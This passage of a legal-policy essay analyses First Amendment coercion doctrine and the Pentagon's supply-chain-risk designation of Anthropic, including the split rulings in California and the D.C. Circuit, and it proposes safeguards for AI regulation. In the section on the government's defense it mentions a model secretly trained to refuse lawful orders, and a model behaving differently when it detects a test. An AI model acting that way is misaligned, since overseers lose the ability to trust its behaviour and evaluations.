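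Coercion claims cover officials who pressure a company to silence another organization. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, investigated insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy. To identify coercion, courts consider an official's wording, tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

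*Vullo* would apply if, for example, a commerce official told a cloud company that its export licensing might go more smoothly if it stopped hosting a developer who had criticized the president. It would apply much less clearly to a request from the official to delay a model for a few weeks of security testing, because the official would not be trying to suppress anyone's opinion.

Such claims are hard to win even when the pressure is real. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals. Customers who had to wait for a model would also struggle to prove that government pressure caused the delay. The developer could prove this more easily,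 but it also has the most to lose by suing its regulator.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

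On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company." About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military.

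The formal designation of March 3 rested on two statutes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases. In a California federal court, it challenged the use of section 3252, a defense procurement law. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

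The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the Pentagon's four-page justification, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the company had kept similar restrictions for two years without anyone in the department calling it a risk. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

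Anthropic also won on authority and procedure. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded that no statute supported banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael had mainly feared that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach models once the Pentagon has deployed them. It could have corrected this mistake if officials had given it notice. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

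The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system, while section 3252 uses "subvert." Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress was concerned with deceptive, deliberate subversion. The majority also found no constitutional violation, so the two courts' disagreement is not only about the wording of the two statutes.

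The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems and defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors and excuses him from giving notice (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

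### The government's defense

By the time of Lin's ruling, the Pentagon had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle. It argued instead that the company might secretly train its own moral views into the next version. A commander would then discover the refusal only when the model failed to do something lawful. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces real uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at oral argument.

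This concern is reasonable, and it is a good reason to buy from someone else. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But the same uncertainty applies to every developer. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit's reading also treats open contract terms much like hostile manipulation, as CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, points out. A developer that states its safety limits in writing would then look riskier than one that keeps quiet about them, even though disclosure laws are meant to encourage that openness.

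This concern about military systems does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing its own suppliers but a very weak one for punishing Anthropic elsewhere.

### Why secret standards protect bad motives

Anthropic could prove retaliation in California largely because the president and the secretary had announced their reasons on social media. More discreet officials would leave much less evidence. Courts usually presume that officials acted properly and review an agency's decision using the file the agency itself compiled. They look beyond that file only when they already have good reason to suspect bad faith.

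A company without direct evidence of retaliation would normally compare its treatment with its competitors'. EFF points out that the June export controls covered Anthropic's models but not others with similar hacking abilities. That looks suspicious, but if the thresholds for government review are classified, a judge can't easily tell whether only Anthropic's models exceeded them. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

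Unexplained approvals are also hard to challenge in court, because courts generally review only final agency decisions with legal consequences. If officials merely ask a company to wait and later tell it to go ahead, they may never make such a decision. The company could still bring a coercion claim, but it would need evidence of a threat, which a phone call may not leave.

Secrecy can also harm an honest administration. If officials withhold a model for a sound reason but never write that reason down, they will struggle to prove later that they would have done the same to a company that had praised them.

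### Safeguards to write into the law

Published criteria help establish the government's authority to act and help companies prove retaliation. If Congress lets the Commerce Department suspend a model that gives attackers a defined level of help, the department has the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine requires. A company that suspects retaliation can then point to any rival whose model reached the same level but was not suspended. The test questions can stay classified as long as a judge can see them.

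Officials should give written reasons and the unclassified evidence before they act, or within a few days in a real emergency. Reasons written at the time are much harder to invent than reasons prepared for a lawsuit. Officials should also record contacts with the White House about the company. This might stop an official who doesn't want to leave a record of a political favor, though it would not have stopped Hegseth.

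Deadlines and prompt court review, the *Freedman* safeguards, also keep an agency from punishing a company by leaving its application undecided. Congress should name a court to hear these cases and let judges order officials to hand over emails when a company presents credible evidence of retaliation. It should also extend this review to AI orders issued under export law, which are mostly exempt from ordinary court challenges. Judges could still defer to the government's technical predictions without deferring on whether it wanted to punish a critic.

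Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again after the emergency has passed. The Center for American Progress would also allow a congressional override. An order's expiry can end a lawsuit before a judge rules on it, so the law should let a company continue its case after the order lapses.

Preemption needs similar limits. Congress could list the state duties it wants to replace and keep each one in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Otherwise a bill with a long delay, like the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act draft, would leave developers under neither set of rules in the meantime.
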